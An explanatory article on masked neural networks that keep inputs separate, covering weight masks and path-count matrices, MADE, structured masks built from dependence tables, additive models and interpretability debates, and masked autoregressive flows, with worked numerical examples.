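# Masked neural networks that keep a separate embedding for each input feature

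## Why ordinary networks lose track of their inputs

A masked neural network is a neural network whose designer has deleted some of its connections so that a given output can depend only on chosen inputs. The designer does this by multiplying the network's weights by a mask, which is a fixed pattern of zeros and ones. With the right mask, one network can take in a patient's age, blood pressure and heart rate and, in a single pass, compute a separate vector of numbers from each one alone. In an ordinary network, it is hard to work out how much of a prediction came from age. The mask makes this easier, but only until the network combines its inputs, which it eventually has to do to predict anything. A question throughout the subject is therefore how far into a network an effect can still be assigned to a single input.

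### What a layer does to its inputs

Most of this work concerns tabular data, such as a spreadsheet with one row per patient and one column per variable. Here, a feature is a column, and $d$ is the number of features. (People who study the internals of language models often use "feature" to mean a concept that the network represents internally.) Columns have no natural order or neighbourhood, unlike the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) gives this as the reason models that treat each feature separately remain competitive on tables.

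A network processes the features in layers. In the notation that Ketenci and colleagues use in *Probabilistic Shapley Value Modeling and Inference* (2024), layer $k$ computes

$$z_k = \mathrm{act}_k(z_{k-1} W_k).$$

Here $z_0$ is the row of $d$ features and $z_k$ is the row of numbers that layer $k$ outputs, one per unit. The entry in row $i$, column $j$ of the weight matrix $W_k$ is the strength of the connection from incoming number $i$ to unit $j$, so multiplying by $W_k$ gives each unit its own weighted sum. The nonlinear activation function $\mathrm{act}_k$ then transforms each sum separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix. Layers usually also add a constant to each sum, but the notation omits it because it doesn't depend on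 the input.

Now take two features and two units, with

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad z_1=\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)\big).$$

For $x=(3,2)$ the layer gives $(1,5)$. Both units already depend on both features, after one layer.

How much of that 1 comes from $x_1$ depends on the order in which the features are set. When both features are zero, the unit is also at zero. Setting $x_1$ to 3 first raises the unit to 3, and then setting $x_2$ to 2 lowers it to 1, so $x_1$ contributes 3 and $x_2$ contributes −2. In the other order, $x_2$ contributes 0, because ReLU turns the negative sum into 0, and $x_1$ then contributes 1. Both pairs of contributions add up to the right total, and the weights give no reason to prefer either. Averaging over the two orders gives 2 and −1, which are called Shapley values. There are good arguments for using them, but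 averaging is still a convention imposed from outside the network.

In this example, a later layer could still recover $x_1$, since half the sum of 1 and 5 is 3, but the network no longer has a separate place for it. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ also contains an interaction, meaning an effect of two or more features that is not a sum of functions of each alone. Moving $x_1$ from 0 to 3 raises the unit by 3 when $x_2=0$ but by only 1 when $x_2=2$. With hundreds of units and several layers, such effects build on one another. Seet and colleagues attribute the poor readability of deep networks to these dense connections, which let many features take part in interactions that are computationally hard to separate.

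They also point to superposition, the tendency of trained networks to represent more concepts than they have units, so that one unit helps encode several unrelated things. Deleting connections does not eliminate superposition, but if age is the only input feature that can reach a unit, everything the unit encodes is about age.

An embedding is a vector that represents some object inside a network. Language models, for instance, have a learned vector for every token (a word or a piece of one). A feature embedding is a vector computed from one feature alone, $z_j=\mathrm{emb}(x_j)$, so an age of 67 might become $(0.4, -1.1, 2.0)$. Having several components is useful because one can rise steadily with age while another stays flat until 80 and then climbs, and later layers can use whichever helps. The row $z_1$ in the example above is also a vector, but it describes the whole patient.

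### Explaining afterwards, or by design

When a network mixes its input features together, the usual response is to train it anyway and explain it later. Such post-hoc methods include LIME, which fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour around one example, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by removing features and recording how the prediction changes. The alternative is a model whose structure is the explanation. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical test for telling the two apart. An interpretable part counts as intrinsic if the model uses it to compute its output, so that changing the part changes the output.

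It's easy to see how post-hoc scores can go astray. Add an output to the small network that simply sums the two units:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2).$$

At $(3,2)$ the output is 6. A small change in $x_2$ leaves $y$ at 6 because the changes in the two units cancel, so a method that measures local sensitivity gives $x_2$ a score of zero. Its Shapley value, measured from a baseline where both features are zero, is 1. Raising $x_2$ to 5 increases $y$ to 8. These results are all correct, but they measure different things, and a doctor who sees a score of zero for blood pressure may well want to know the effect of a larger change. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism in general terms, arguing that attribution scores often measure local sensitivity, which need not match the effect of an intervention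 that a person cares about.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers attribution methods that are complete (the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline) and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores). SHAP is one of these. The paper proves that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, such methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. This doesn't make every SHAP score worthless, and the paper recommends deciding exactly what you want to know, then evaluating the model repeatedly to find out. A malicious provider can also manipulate local explanations, and *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) lists several demonstrations of this.

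In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for building the explanation into the model. She argues that if a separate explanation matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the original model. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its reader usually can't tell where. Even an explanation that reproduced every prediction could be wrong about how the model works, because two models can make the same predictions using different features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her datasets, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions quite well and still be false about the computation. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this error in its analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score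 that US courts use.

Rudin also argues that models can be interpretable without being less accurate. She reports that simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. In her work on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved the predictions considerably more than changing the algorithm did.

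The review *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that many real problems do not fit any intrinsically explainable model. It also relays an argument that doctors owe their patients whatever technology gives the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. *No silver bullet* argues that we should compute rigorous explanations even for models considered interpretable, because an explanation that a person reads off by inspection can contain arbitrarily many redundant features.

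The genomics objection seems the more serious one for masked networks, and its importance depends on the size of the accuracy gap. The gap is often small for tabular data, though Seet and colleagues expect simple additive models to be less accurate where high-order interactions dominate. Outside tabular data, Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model with a built-in layer of human-readable concepts. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute, and the performance lost to the concept layer did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B doesn't use per-feature masks, so this result is little evidence about the accuracy of masked networks, but it suggests that built-in structure can work in large models.

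### The additive model as a reference point

The cleanest example of explanation by design is older than all of these arguments. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, took ordinary regression, in which each variable enters as a number times a coefficient, and replaced each of those terms with a smooth function of the variable. The result is the generalised additive model, or GAM:

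$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_d(x_d).$$

On the left, $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the expected outcome and $g$ is a fixed link function. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death in hospital, $g$ is usually the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. On the right, $\beta$ is a constant and each $f_j$ is a shape function.

A shape function is readable because it has a single argument. A plot of $f_j(x_j)$ against $x_j$ shows that feature's contribution for every patient, whatever the other features are. The $d$ curves and the constant make up the whole model, so a reader could compute a prediction from the printed page. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) calls such plots an "exact description" of how the model computes a prediction, whereas a LIME fit is only an approximation.

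Adding 5 to $f_1$ everywhere and subtracting 5 from $f_2$ changes no prediction, so the height of a single curve means nothing without an extra condition. The standard condition is that each $f_j$ averages zero over the data. A contribution of +0.8 for age then means 0.8 above the average contribution of age.

Readers of these plots can easily forget that contributions add up on the scale of the link function $g$ and generally not on the scale of probabilities. A contribution of +0.8 in log-odds moves a patient from a 50% risk to about 69%, but from a 5% risk to about 10%.

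A GAM keeps its features apart until the final sum, so it can't represent interactions. For example, no choice of $f_1(x_1)$ and $f_2(x_2)$ adds up to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ over all inputs. Modellers often add terms $f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$ for pairs of features. A person can still view each of these as a contour plot, although 20 features already make 190 possible pairs. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pairwise functions produced by popular methods have such irregular contours and sharp local jumps that practitioners cannot meaningfully interpret them or check them against what they know. Terms of one or two features can always be plotted, but the plots may not be simple, and they don't help if the features themselves mean nothing to the reader.

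### Weight masks and input masks

The word "mask" has two meanings in this literature, and the difference matters a great deal later on.

A weight mask is a fixed matrix $M_k$ of zeros and ones with the same shape as the weight matrix. The layer uses $W_k=W'_k\odot M_k$, where $W'_k$ holds the trainable weights and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. A zero in $M_k$ removes a connection for every patient, both during and after training. In the two-unit example, a mask with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere turns the layer into $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$, so each unit depends on only one feature.

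An input mask is a vector $m$, with one entry per feature, that hides some features of one example. It can change from patient to patient or from one training step to the next. Masking is the natural way to find out, for example, what a model would predict without knowing a patient's blood pressure.

The two do meet in the first layer. Afchar and Hennequin (2020), in *Making Neural Networks Interpretable with Attribution*, use the identity that, in the row notation above, reads

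$$(x\odot m)\,W=x\,\tilde W,$$

where $\tilde W$ is $W$ with zeros in the rows of the hidden features. Hiding blood pressure from a layer is the same as cutting every connection that leaves blood pressure. But an input mask hides the feature from all the units at once. A weight mask can hide it from one unit and leave it visible to the next, and separate feature embeddings depend on exactly that.

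Masked language modelling belongs with input masks. During training, a program replaces random tokens in a text with a placeholder and the model has to reconstruct the originals, while the network keeps all its connections. Pruning looks more like a weight mask because it deletes connections, but its purpose is to keep the valuable ones, usually in a smaller network. Even after pruning removes 90% of a network's connections, there may still be a route from every input to every output, in which case the network is no easier to trace than before.

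Weight masks that control which inputs reach which outputs go back at least to *MADE* (Germain, Gregor and colleagues, 2015), which used them to predict each variable only from the ones before it in some ordering. Afchar and Hennequin applied them to attribution in 2020, so that each unit depended on a known set of inputs. Neural additive models, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced around the same time, keep features separate by giving each one its own small network. *Structured Neural Networks for Density Estimation and Causal Inference* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023) extended weight masks from full orderings to sparser patterns of dependence. The masked embedding neural network (MENN), which Ketenci and colleagues first described in February 2024 and revised in September 2025, uses weight masks to give every feature its own embedding inside a single network.

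## How a binary mask on the weights blocks an input

### The masked layer

In the notation of Ketenci and colleagues, a masked layer computes $z_k=\mathrm{act}_k(z_{k-1}W_k)$ with $W_k=W'_k\odot M_k$, so a zero in $M_k$ deletes a connection whatever value training gives the stored weight in $W'_k$. But a single mask describes a single layer, and an input with no direct connection to a unit may still reach it through other units. To follow an input through the whole network, multiply the masks together:

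$$P=M_1M_2\cdots M_L.$$

This is the path-count matrix, with one row per input and one column per output. For a network with one hidden layer, its entries are

$$P_{ij}=\sum_k (M_1)_{ik}(M_2)_{kj}.$$

The term for hidden unit $k$ is 1 if the connections from input $i$ to unit $k$ and from unit $k$ to output $j$ are both open, and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the number of open paths from input $i$ to output $j$. Each additional mask extends the paths by one layer. Germain and colleagues put outputs in the rows and multiply in the reverse order, so their matrix is the transpose of this one.

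### Why a zero entry is a guarantee

If $P_{ij}=0$, output $j$ cannot depend on input $i$, no matter what weights the network learns. The chain rule shows why. Write $a_k$ for the sum that enters hidden unit $k$ and $b_j$ for the sum that enters output $j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}=\mathrm{act}_2'(b_j)\sum_k (W'_1)_{ik}(M_1)_{ik}\;\mathrm{act}_1'(a_k)\;(W'_2)_{kj}(M_2)_{kj}.$$

Each term in the sum corresponds to one path and contains the mask product $(M_1)_{ik}(M_2)_{kj}$, along with weights and slopes that can take any value. The mask products are never negative, so if they add up to zero, each one is zero, and so is the derivative with respect to $x_i$. This holds for all input values, so the output doesn't change when $x_i$ changes. The same argument applies to a deeper network, where the sum has one term per path and each term contains one mask entry per layer.

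The chain rule can still miss a dependence when an activation function's derivative is uninformative. *Computing Sparse Jacobians and Hessians Using Algorithmic Differentiation* (2021) gives the example of a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Its value depends on its input, but its derivative is zero wherever it exists.

A second argument doesn't use derivatives. When $x_i$ changes, we mark every unit whose value might change. In the first layer, these are the units with an open connection from $x_i$. In each later layer, they are the units with an open connection from a marked unit. Every other unit receives the same inputs as before, so its output stays the same. An output of the network can therefore change only if an open path leads to it from $x_i$. This argument works for any activation function that acts on each unit separately, including step functions, but it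 fails for normalisation layers, which rescale each unit using the values of other units.

Engineers used this kind of bookkeeping before masked networks existed, to find which entries of a large matrix of derivatives are always zero so that they could compute the rest faster. Hill and Dalle (2025), in *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger*, describe the technique as a "binarization of the chain rule", in which the program carries forward only whether each derivative can be non-zero. The path-count matrix works the same way, but carries forward counts instead of yes-or-no values.

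The guarantee holds for real numbers, but programs often store missing data as NaN ("not a number"). Almost any calculation that includes a NaN returns NaN, including multiplication by zero. If a program implements the mask by multiplying by zeros, one missing blood pressure stored as NaN will turn every unit in the first layer into NaN, including those that should depend only on age. Filling in missing values before they reach the network prevents this.

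In *NaN-Propagation*, Sharpe (2025) traces dependencies in engineering software whose code he cannot inspect. He feeds in a NaN and records which outputs become NaN. On a masked network that multiplies by zeros, this test would wrongly show that every output depends on every input, because NaN times zero is still NaN. A better test there is to change one input to a different ordinary number and check that the outputs masked from that input stay exactly the same.

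### Why a positive entry is only a possibility

A positive entry in the path-count matrix means that information can flow from the feature to the output, although Ketenci and colleagues write that it does flow. Training may leave a weight of zero on the only open path. Two paths may also cancel, as when two hidden units compute the same function of age and the output adds one and subtracts the other. Sharpe's simplest example is the function $x-x$. Or the path may run through a unit that is never active, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\text{age})$, which outputs zero for every patient because age is never negative.

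A unit that is inactive for only some patients is more likely to be misread. $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{age}-80)$ has a slope of zero at age 67 and a slope of one at 85. Someone who checks the derivative only at 67 could wrongly conclude that the unit ignores age, when only small changes in age have no effect for that patient. Hill and Dalle distinguish local patterns of zeros, which hold at one point, from global patterns, which hold everywhere. The zeros in a path-count matrix are global.

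The usual way to find dependencies in a program that cannot be inspected is to estimate its derivatives at one representative point and assume that a zero derivative means no dependency. This fails for $x^2$ at $x=0$, where the derivative is zero even though the output depends on $x$. Sharpe shows that on a model of aircraft wing weight with 38 inputs and 37 outputs, this method missed dozens of dependencies that the NaN test found.

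It's tempting to get a sharper answer by multiplying the trained weight matrices instead of the masks. But take one input, two hidden units and one output, with

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product $W_1W_2$ is zero because the signs cancel, but with ReLU in the hidden layer the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=|x|$.

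Lachapelle, Brouillard and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning*, avoid this by multiplying the absolute values of the weights. A zero in that product guarantees independence, and unlike the path-count matrix, the product also reveals paths that training has closed with a zero weight. It still can't detect two paths that cancel. They want to learn which variables influence which, so they start with the connections open and use a constraint during training to push some of these products towards zero. Training doesn't reach exact zeros, so whenever the total strength from one variable to another falls below $10^{-4}$, they permanently delete that input with a mask. In the networks covered here, the designer chooses the zeros before training.

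The uncertainty about positive entries does little harm when the goal is to keep features separate. If a designer wants a vector that depends on age alone, the zeros for all the other features guarantee that none of them affects it, and an open path from age that turns out to be useless only wastes some computation. The size of an entry doesn't measure importance either, because one path with large weights can have more effect than a hundred paths with tiny ones.

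### Why training does not undo the mask

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The program calculates how the loss (a measure of the network's error) would change with each weight, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. Writing $\ell$ for the loss, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W'_k}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_k}\odot M_k.$$

Wherever the mask is zero, so is the gradient of the stored weight.

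Suppose a mask deletes a connection whose stored weight is 0.37, and raising its effective weight above zero would reduce the loss at a rate of 2 per unit. Without the mask, a weight initialized to zero would move to 0.2 after one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1, restoring the connection. With the mask, the gradient for the stored weight is $-2\times 0=0$, so the stored weight stays at 0.37 and the layer still uses $0.37\times 0=0$.

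The stored value of a masked weight doesn't affect the layer's output. Some training methods shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would change the 0.37, but the layer would still multiply the result by zero. The training algorithm of Germain and colleagues applies the mask when computing both the network's output and the gradients. It also uses the masked weights to pass errors back to earlier layers, so a deleted connection contributes nothing in either direction.

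### MADE: allowing only the earlier inputs

Germain and colleagues developed their masks for density estimation, the task of learning how probable each possible record is. For example, three yes-or-no facts about a patient, smoking ($x_1$), high blood pressure ($x_2$) and heart disease ($x_3$), give eight possible records. A valid model must assign them probabilities that add up to 1.

The starting point was the autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. For yes-or-no data, each output is a number between 0 and 1 that looks like the probability of a yes. But an autoencoder with enough hidden units can copy its input. It would then assign each of the eight possible records a probability of 1, for a total of 8 instead of 1.

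The product rule of probability offers a way out:

$$p(x_1,x_2,x_3)=p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)\,p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2).$$

Let output 1 be the probability that $x_1$ is a yes, computed from no inputs. Let output 2 be the probability that $x_2$ is a yes, computed from $x_1$ alone, and let output 3 be the probability that $x_3$ is a yes, computed from $x_1$ and $x_2$. No output can copy its own input any more. The probabilities of all combinations of answers also add up to 1 for any weights, because the probabilities of yes and no for $x_3$ add up to 1 for any fixed $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the same is then true for $x_2$ and finally for $x_1$. If the model gives smoking a probability of 0.3, high blood pressure 0.6 for smokers, and heart disease 0.2 for smokers with normal blood pressure, then the probability of being a smoker with normal blood pressure and heart disease is $0.3\times 0.4\times 0.2=0.024$.

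The masks have to enforce this pattern for all outputs at once. MADE does it by giving each hidden unit $k$ a degree $m(k)$, a whole number from 1 to $d-1$. A unit of degree 2 may depend on the first two inputs and no others. Two rules then determine every connection:

- Input $i$ connects to hidden unit $k$ if $i\le m(k)$.
- Hidden unit $k$ connects to output $j$ if $m(k)<j$.

An open path from input $i$ to output $j$ must pass through a hidden unit $k$ whose degree $m(k)$ satisfies $i\le m(k)<j$, which is possible only if $i<j$. The second inequality is strict because output $j$ must not depend on input $j$. MADE leaves out units of degree $d$, which would depend on all the inputs and so could not feed any output, and units of degree 0, which would depend on no inputs and so be constant.

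Now take three inputs and four hidden units of degrees 1, 1, 2 and 2. The rules give

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\0&1&1\\0&0&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and so

$$P=M_1M_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2&4\\0&0&2\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column belongs to the output for smoking. Its three zeros block every path to that output from smoking, blood pressure and heart disease. The output can still learn how common smoking is through the constant that the layer adds.

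The 2 in the second column means that two paths lead from smoking to the output for blood pressure, one through each unit of degree 1. The zeros below it mean that neither blood pressure itself nor heart disease can affect this output.

In the third column, the 4 means that smoking reaches the output for heart disease through all four hidden units, and the 2 means that blood pressure reaches it through the two units of degree 2. The final zero means that heart disease cannot affect its own prediction. The whole third row is zero, so the network never uses $x_3$ to predict anything. Training uses $x_3$ only as the target for output 3.

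A deeper network needs one more rule: a hidden unit connects to a unit in the next hidden layer only if the degree does not decrease. Suppose we insert a second hidden layer with two units, of degrees 1 and 2. The path-count matrix becomes

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&2&6\\0&0&2\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

One count has grown, but the zeros are in the same places.

### How the degrees can delete too much

Germain and colleagues drew the degrees at random. Chen and colleagues prove that this can delete dependencies the model needs. In the small example, there is a 1 in 8 chance that all four units get the same degree. If they all have degree 1, the output for heart disease loses its connection to blood pressure. If they all have degree 2, the output for blood pressure loses its connection to smoking.

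Larger networks can have this problem too, because input $m$ cannot reach output $m+1$ whenever no unit has degree $m$. Germain and colleagues used networks with 500 units per hidden layer. One of their datasets, Adult, has 123 inputs. With one hidden layer, a random draw would leave out about 2 of the 122 possible degrees on average. For their dataset with 500 inputs, it would leave out about 183 of 499.

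In their experiments, they partly fixed this by adding direct connections from each input to all later outputs, with a separate mask. These connections restore a missing dependency, but only as one weighted term in the output's final sum. A simpler fix is to assign the degrees evenly, as in the worked example, which covers every degree as long as each hidden layer has at least $d-1$ units. MADE's rules are always meant to produce the same triangular pattern, though, and Chen and colleagues later constructed masks for other patterns.

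The variables can also be put in a different order, since the product rule holds for any order. Germain and colleagues could change the order by renumbering the inputs and rebuilding the masks, while keeping the same trained weights. In some experiments they cycled through a list of masks during training and averaged the probabilities from those masks at the end. Each mask still guarantees that an output depends only on inputs earlier in that mask's order, but the average can depend on inputs that an individual mask would have blocked.

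### What MADE achieved, and where its masks are now

Germain and colleagues acknowledge that a version of MADE with one hidden layer existed in 2000. They extended it to deeper networks and to changing input orders. On eight binary datasets, MADE was among the best models on half and competitive on the others. On black-and-white images of handwritten digits, their best version had an average negative log-likelihood of 86.64, where lower is better. An earlier autoregressive network called NADE scored 88.33 with one hidden layer. A two-layer variant of NADE that averaged over 128 input orders did better than MADE, at 85.10.

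MADE's larger advantage was speed. A deep NADE needs a separate pass through the network for each input, or 784 passes for one of these images, while MADE needs one pass for each ordering of the inputs. Training a one-layer MADE with 8,000 hidden units took about 14 seconds per epoch, compared with about 130 seconds for a NADE with 500 hidden units. Masks let a network compute many outputs in parallel, each from only its permitted inputs, and separate feature embeddings also rely on this.

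The main use of these masks today is in normalizing flows. A flow is an invertible function that turns simple random noise into realistic data, and turns data back into noise. *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017) built one by stacking MADE networks. Each layer of the flow starts from noise values $u_1,\dots,u_d$ and computes

$$x_j=u_j\,e^{\alpha_j}+\mu_j,$$

where a MADE network calculates $\mu_j$ and $\alpha_j$ from $x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}$. Each variable now needs two outputs instead of one, so the designer repeats the columns of the last mask. Both outputs then have the same permitted inputs.

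To find the probability density of $x$, the program recovers the noise with $u_j=(x_j-\mu_j)e^{-\alpha_j}$ and corrects for how much the function stretches or compresses space. That correction is the determinant of a $d\times d$ matrix of derivatives, which is normally expensive for large $d$. Here, $u_j$ depends only on $x_1,\dots,x_j$, so the matrix is triangular and its determinant is just the product of its diagonal entries:

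$$\log p(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big(\log p(u_j)-\alpha_j\big).$$

Cosso (2026), in *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional normalizing Flows*, uses such a flow in particle physics. A calorimeter measures a particle's energy from the shower of secondary particles it sets off inside the detector, and simulating these showers in fine detail takes a lot of computing. Cosso trained a flow to generate a detailed shower from a coarse one. The coarse measurements enter as extra inputs that no mask blocks, while each variable of the detailed shower can depend only on the earlier ones and the coarse measurements. Calculating the density of a known shower takes one parallel pass through each MADE network. Generating a new shower is slower, because the flow must produce $x_1$ before it can compute $\mu_2$ and $\alpha_2$, and so on for each variable.

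Flows of this kind usually stack several MADE networks and change the order of the variables between them. *Testing machine-learned distributions against Monte Carlo data* (2026), which applies them to a phase transition in nuclear matter, does this so that the model as a whole doesn't favour one order. After two layers with opposite orders, every variable can depend on every other. Each layer's own matrix of derivatives is still triangular, which is enough to calculate the density. But an effect can no longer be traced to a single input from the masks, because the zeros of the separate layers are lost when the layers are combined.

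## Masks for chosen groups and patterns of inputs

MADE's masks encode only an order of the variables, but designers often know more about how the variables are related. A doctor may be sure that one measurement does not depend directly on another, or may want one part of a network to depend only on laboratory results and another only on the patient's history. Chen and colleagues showed how to build masks for any such pattern, and they call the result a structured neural network.

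### From a table of dependences to layer masks

The designer starts with a table $A$ that has one row per input and one column per output. An entry $A_{ij}=1$ means that output $j$ may depend on input $i$, and a zero forbids it. The task is to find layer masks whose path-count matrix $P$ has its zeros in exactly the same places as $A$. (Chen and colleagues, like Germain and colleagues, put outputs in the rows.)

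Take four variables in the order age, smoking, blood pressure and heart disease, with one output to predict each. Suppose smoking depends on age, blood pressure on age and smoking, and heart disease on smoking and blood pressure but not directly on age. A cardiologist would object, but it keeps the table small:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

MADE's rules have no way of imposing the zero in the top right corner, because age comes before heart disease in the order.

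In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit creates a path from every input it receives to every output it feeds, so $A$ must allow all of these pairs. For example, a unit that receives age and smoking may feed only the output for blood pressure. The masks fit $A$ if every unit meets this condition and the units together provide a path for every 1 in $A$.

Many sets of masks can implement the same table. The simplest uses $M_1=A$ and the identity matrix as $M_2$, which works for any table and gives each output one private hidden unit. But one hidden unit can't compute much. In a wider layer, the designer could duplicate units or let several outputs share them, and needs something other than the table to choose between these options.

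### Counting paths

Chen and colleagues mainly tested the hypothesis that a masked network is more expressive, and generalises better, when more paths remain open. Their main objective is therefore to maximise the total number of paths, $\sum_{ij}P_{ij}$. A variant subtracts the variance of the entries,

$$\sum_{ij}P_{ij}-\mathrm{Var}(P),$$

so that the paths don't pile up on a few outputs.

Some masks that fit are easy to find, as the identity matrix shows, but finding the masks with the most paths is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly for all large tables. A unit with $a$ inputs and $b$ outputs contributes $ab$ paths, so the best place for a spare unit is a block of $a$ rows and $b$ columns of $A$ that contains only ones, with $ab$ as large as possible. There are $2^d$ sets of rows to consider. The variance penalty is needed because, once the units cover every 1 in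 the table, the plain objective allows all the remaining units to go on the same largest block.

Chen and colleagues could find exact solutions reasonably quickly for up to about 20 variables with a commercial solver. Beyond that, the search required too much computation even on clusters with several GPUs, so they wrote a greedy algorithm that builds the masks in one pass without revising earlier choices.

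### The greedy algorithm on a small table

The algorithm has two steps:

- Copy the non-zero columns of $A$ into the columns of $M_1$, starting again from the first one when they run out, until every hidden unit has a column.
- Connect each output to all the hidden units, then delete its connection to any unit that receives an input forbidden for that output.

The table above has three non-zero columns, which allow age alone, age and smoking, and smoking and blood pressure. With four hidden units, the fourth repeats the first:

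$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&1\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output for heart disease starts with connections from all four units. It may not depend on age, and age reaches units 1, 2 and 4, so the algorithm deletes those three connections and leaves unit 3. Doing the same for the other outputs gives

$$M_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=M_1M_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2&3&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

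$P$ has zeros in the same places as $A$. There are eight paths, the most that four units can give here, because no block of ones in this table has more than two entries.

Another solution with eight paths replaces the repeated unit with one that receives only smoking and feeds the outputs for blood pressure and heart disease. The five non-zero counts change from 2, 3, 1, 1, 1 to 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, and the variance over all 16 entries falls from 0.75 to 0.625, so this solution scores better on the objective with the penalty. The greedy algorithm can't find it because the algorithm only uses sets of inputs that appear as columns of the table, and no output has smoking as its only permitted input. For the same reason, the algorithm can miss solutions with more paths. On random tables, Chen and colleagues found that the exact solver's advantage in path count was clearest when the table was very sparse.

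In the second step of the algorithm, a unit feeds an output only if the output may use all the unit's inputs. As long as there is a hidden unit for every distinct non-zero column, each output has at least one unit with exactly its permitted inputs, so it never loses a dependence by accident, as it can with MADE's random degrees. This subset rule also works between successive hidden layers. MADE is the special case in which each set consists of the first $m$ inputs.

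*Estimation-Prediction Tradeoff in Causal Probabilistic Temporal Graphs* (Ur Rahman, 2026) poses the same problem as future work. Ur Rahman generates artificial networks whose links switch on and off for known causes, and he would like to use neural networks as the causal mechanisms without adding any causes. The subset rule already solves this problem. He also requires every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the input, which is more than the pattern needs, since three hidden units are enough for the four inputs above.

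### How much the choice of masks matters

To compare the algorithms, Chen and colleagues trained networks on artificial yes-or-no data with 20 variables and a known table. In one dataset, each variable depended on every second variable before it. With 2,000 examples, MADE's average negative log-likelihood was 8.364, where lower is better. The greedy masks scored 8.315, and the exact solutions scored 8.314 with and without the variance penalty. Across all the datasets, the greedy and exact masks' scores never differed by more than about 0.01, while the reported sampling error was at least 0.12, so the extra paths in the exact solutions made no measurable difference.

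The lead over MADE was also small, at most 0.05, but it appeared on every dataset. It may well be real despite the larger sampling error, because all the models were tested on the same records. *Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning* (2026) also adopts the idea that more connections make a masked network more expressive and faster to train. That must be true up to a point, since one private unit per output is clearly too few, but these experiments suggest that the exact count soon stops mattering.

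The allocation of hidden units can still matter when most outputs depend on the same variable. Chen and colleagues tested a table in which one output depends on the second variable and all the others depend on the first. An algorithm from the software library Zuko divides the hidden units equally between distinct columns, so that one output gets half of them. The greedy algorithm copies repeated columns as often as they occur, so nearly all the units go to the other outputs. With 50 variables and 50 hidden units, the greedy masks scored 0.43 and Zuko's scored 1.33. With 1,024 of each, the scores were −18.7 and −14.6. (Scores for continuous data can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.) The 95% intervals over five runs didn't overlap in either case.

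All of these tests used the true table. The true table is unknown for images of handwritten digits, so Chen and colleagues assumed that each pixel depends only on earlier pixels in a square window around it. The window reached 10 pixels in each direction, a size they chose after an extensive search. With 1,000 training images, the structured network gave higher likelihoods to test images than MADE did, and both networks generated reasonable-looking digits. A mistaken 0 in the table is riskier than a mistaken 1, because the network can learn to ignore an unnecessary input, but no amount of data can restore a dependence that the mask forbids.

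Causal questions depend more directly on the table. Chen and colleagues built a normalizing flow from structured networks and used it to predict the effects of interventions (what happens to heart disease if people stop smoking) and counterfactuals (what would have happened to this patient without smoking). They compared it with CAREFL, an earlier causal flow, on artificial systems of 5 and 10 variables with linear equations. Over ten runs, using the known table reduced the average error for many variables, but not all.

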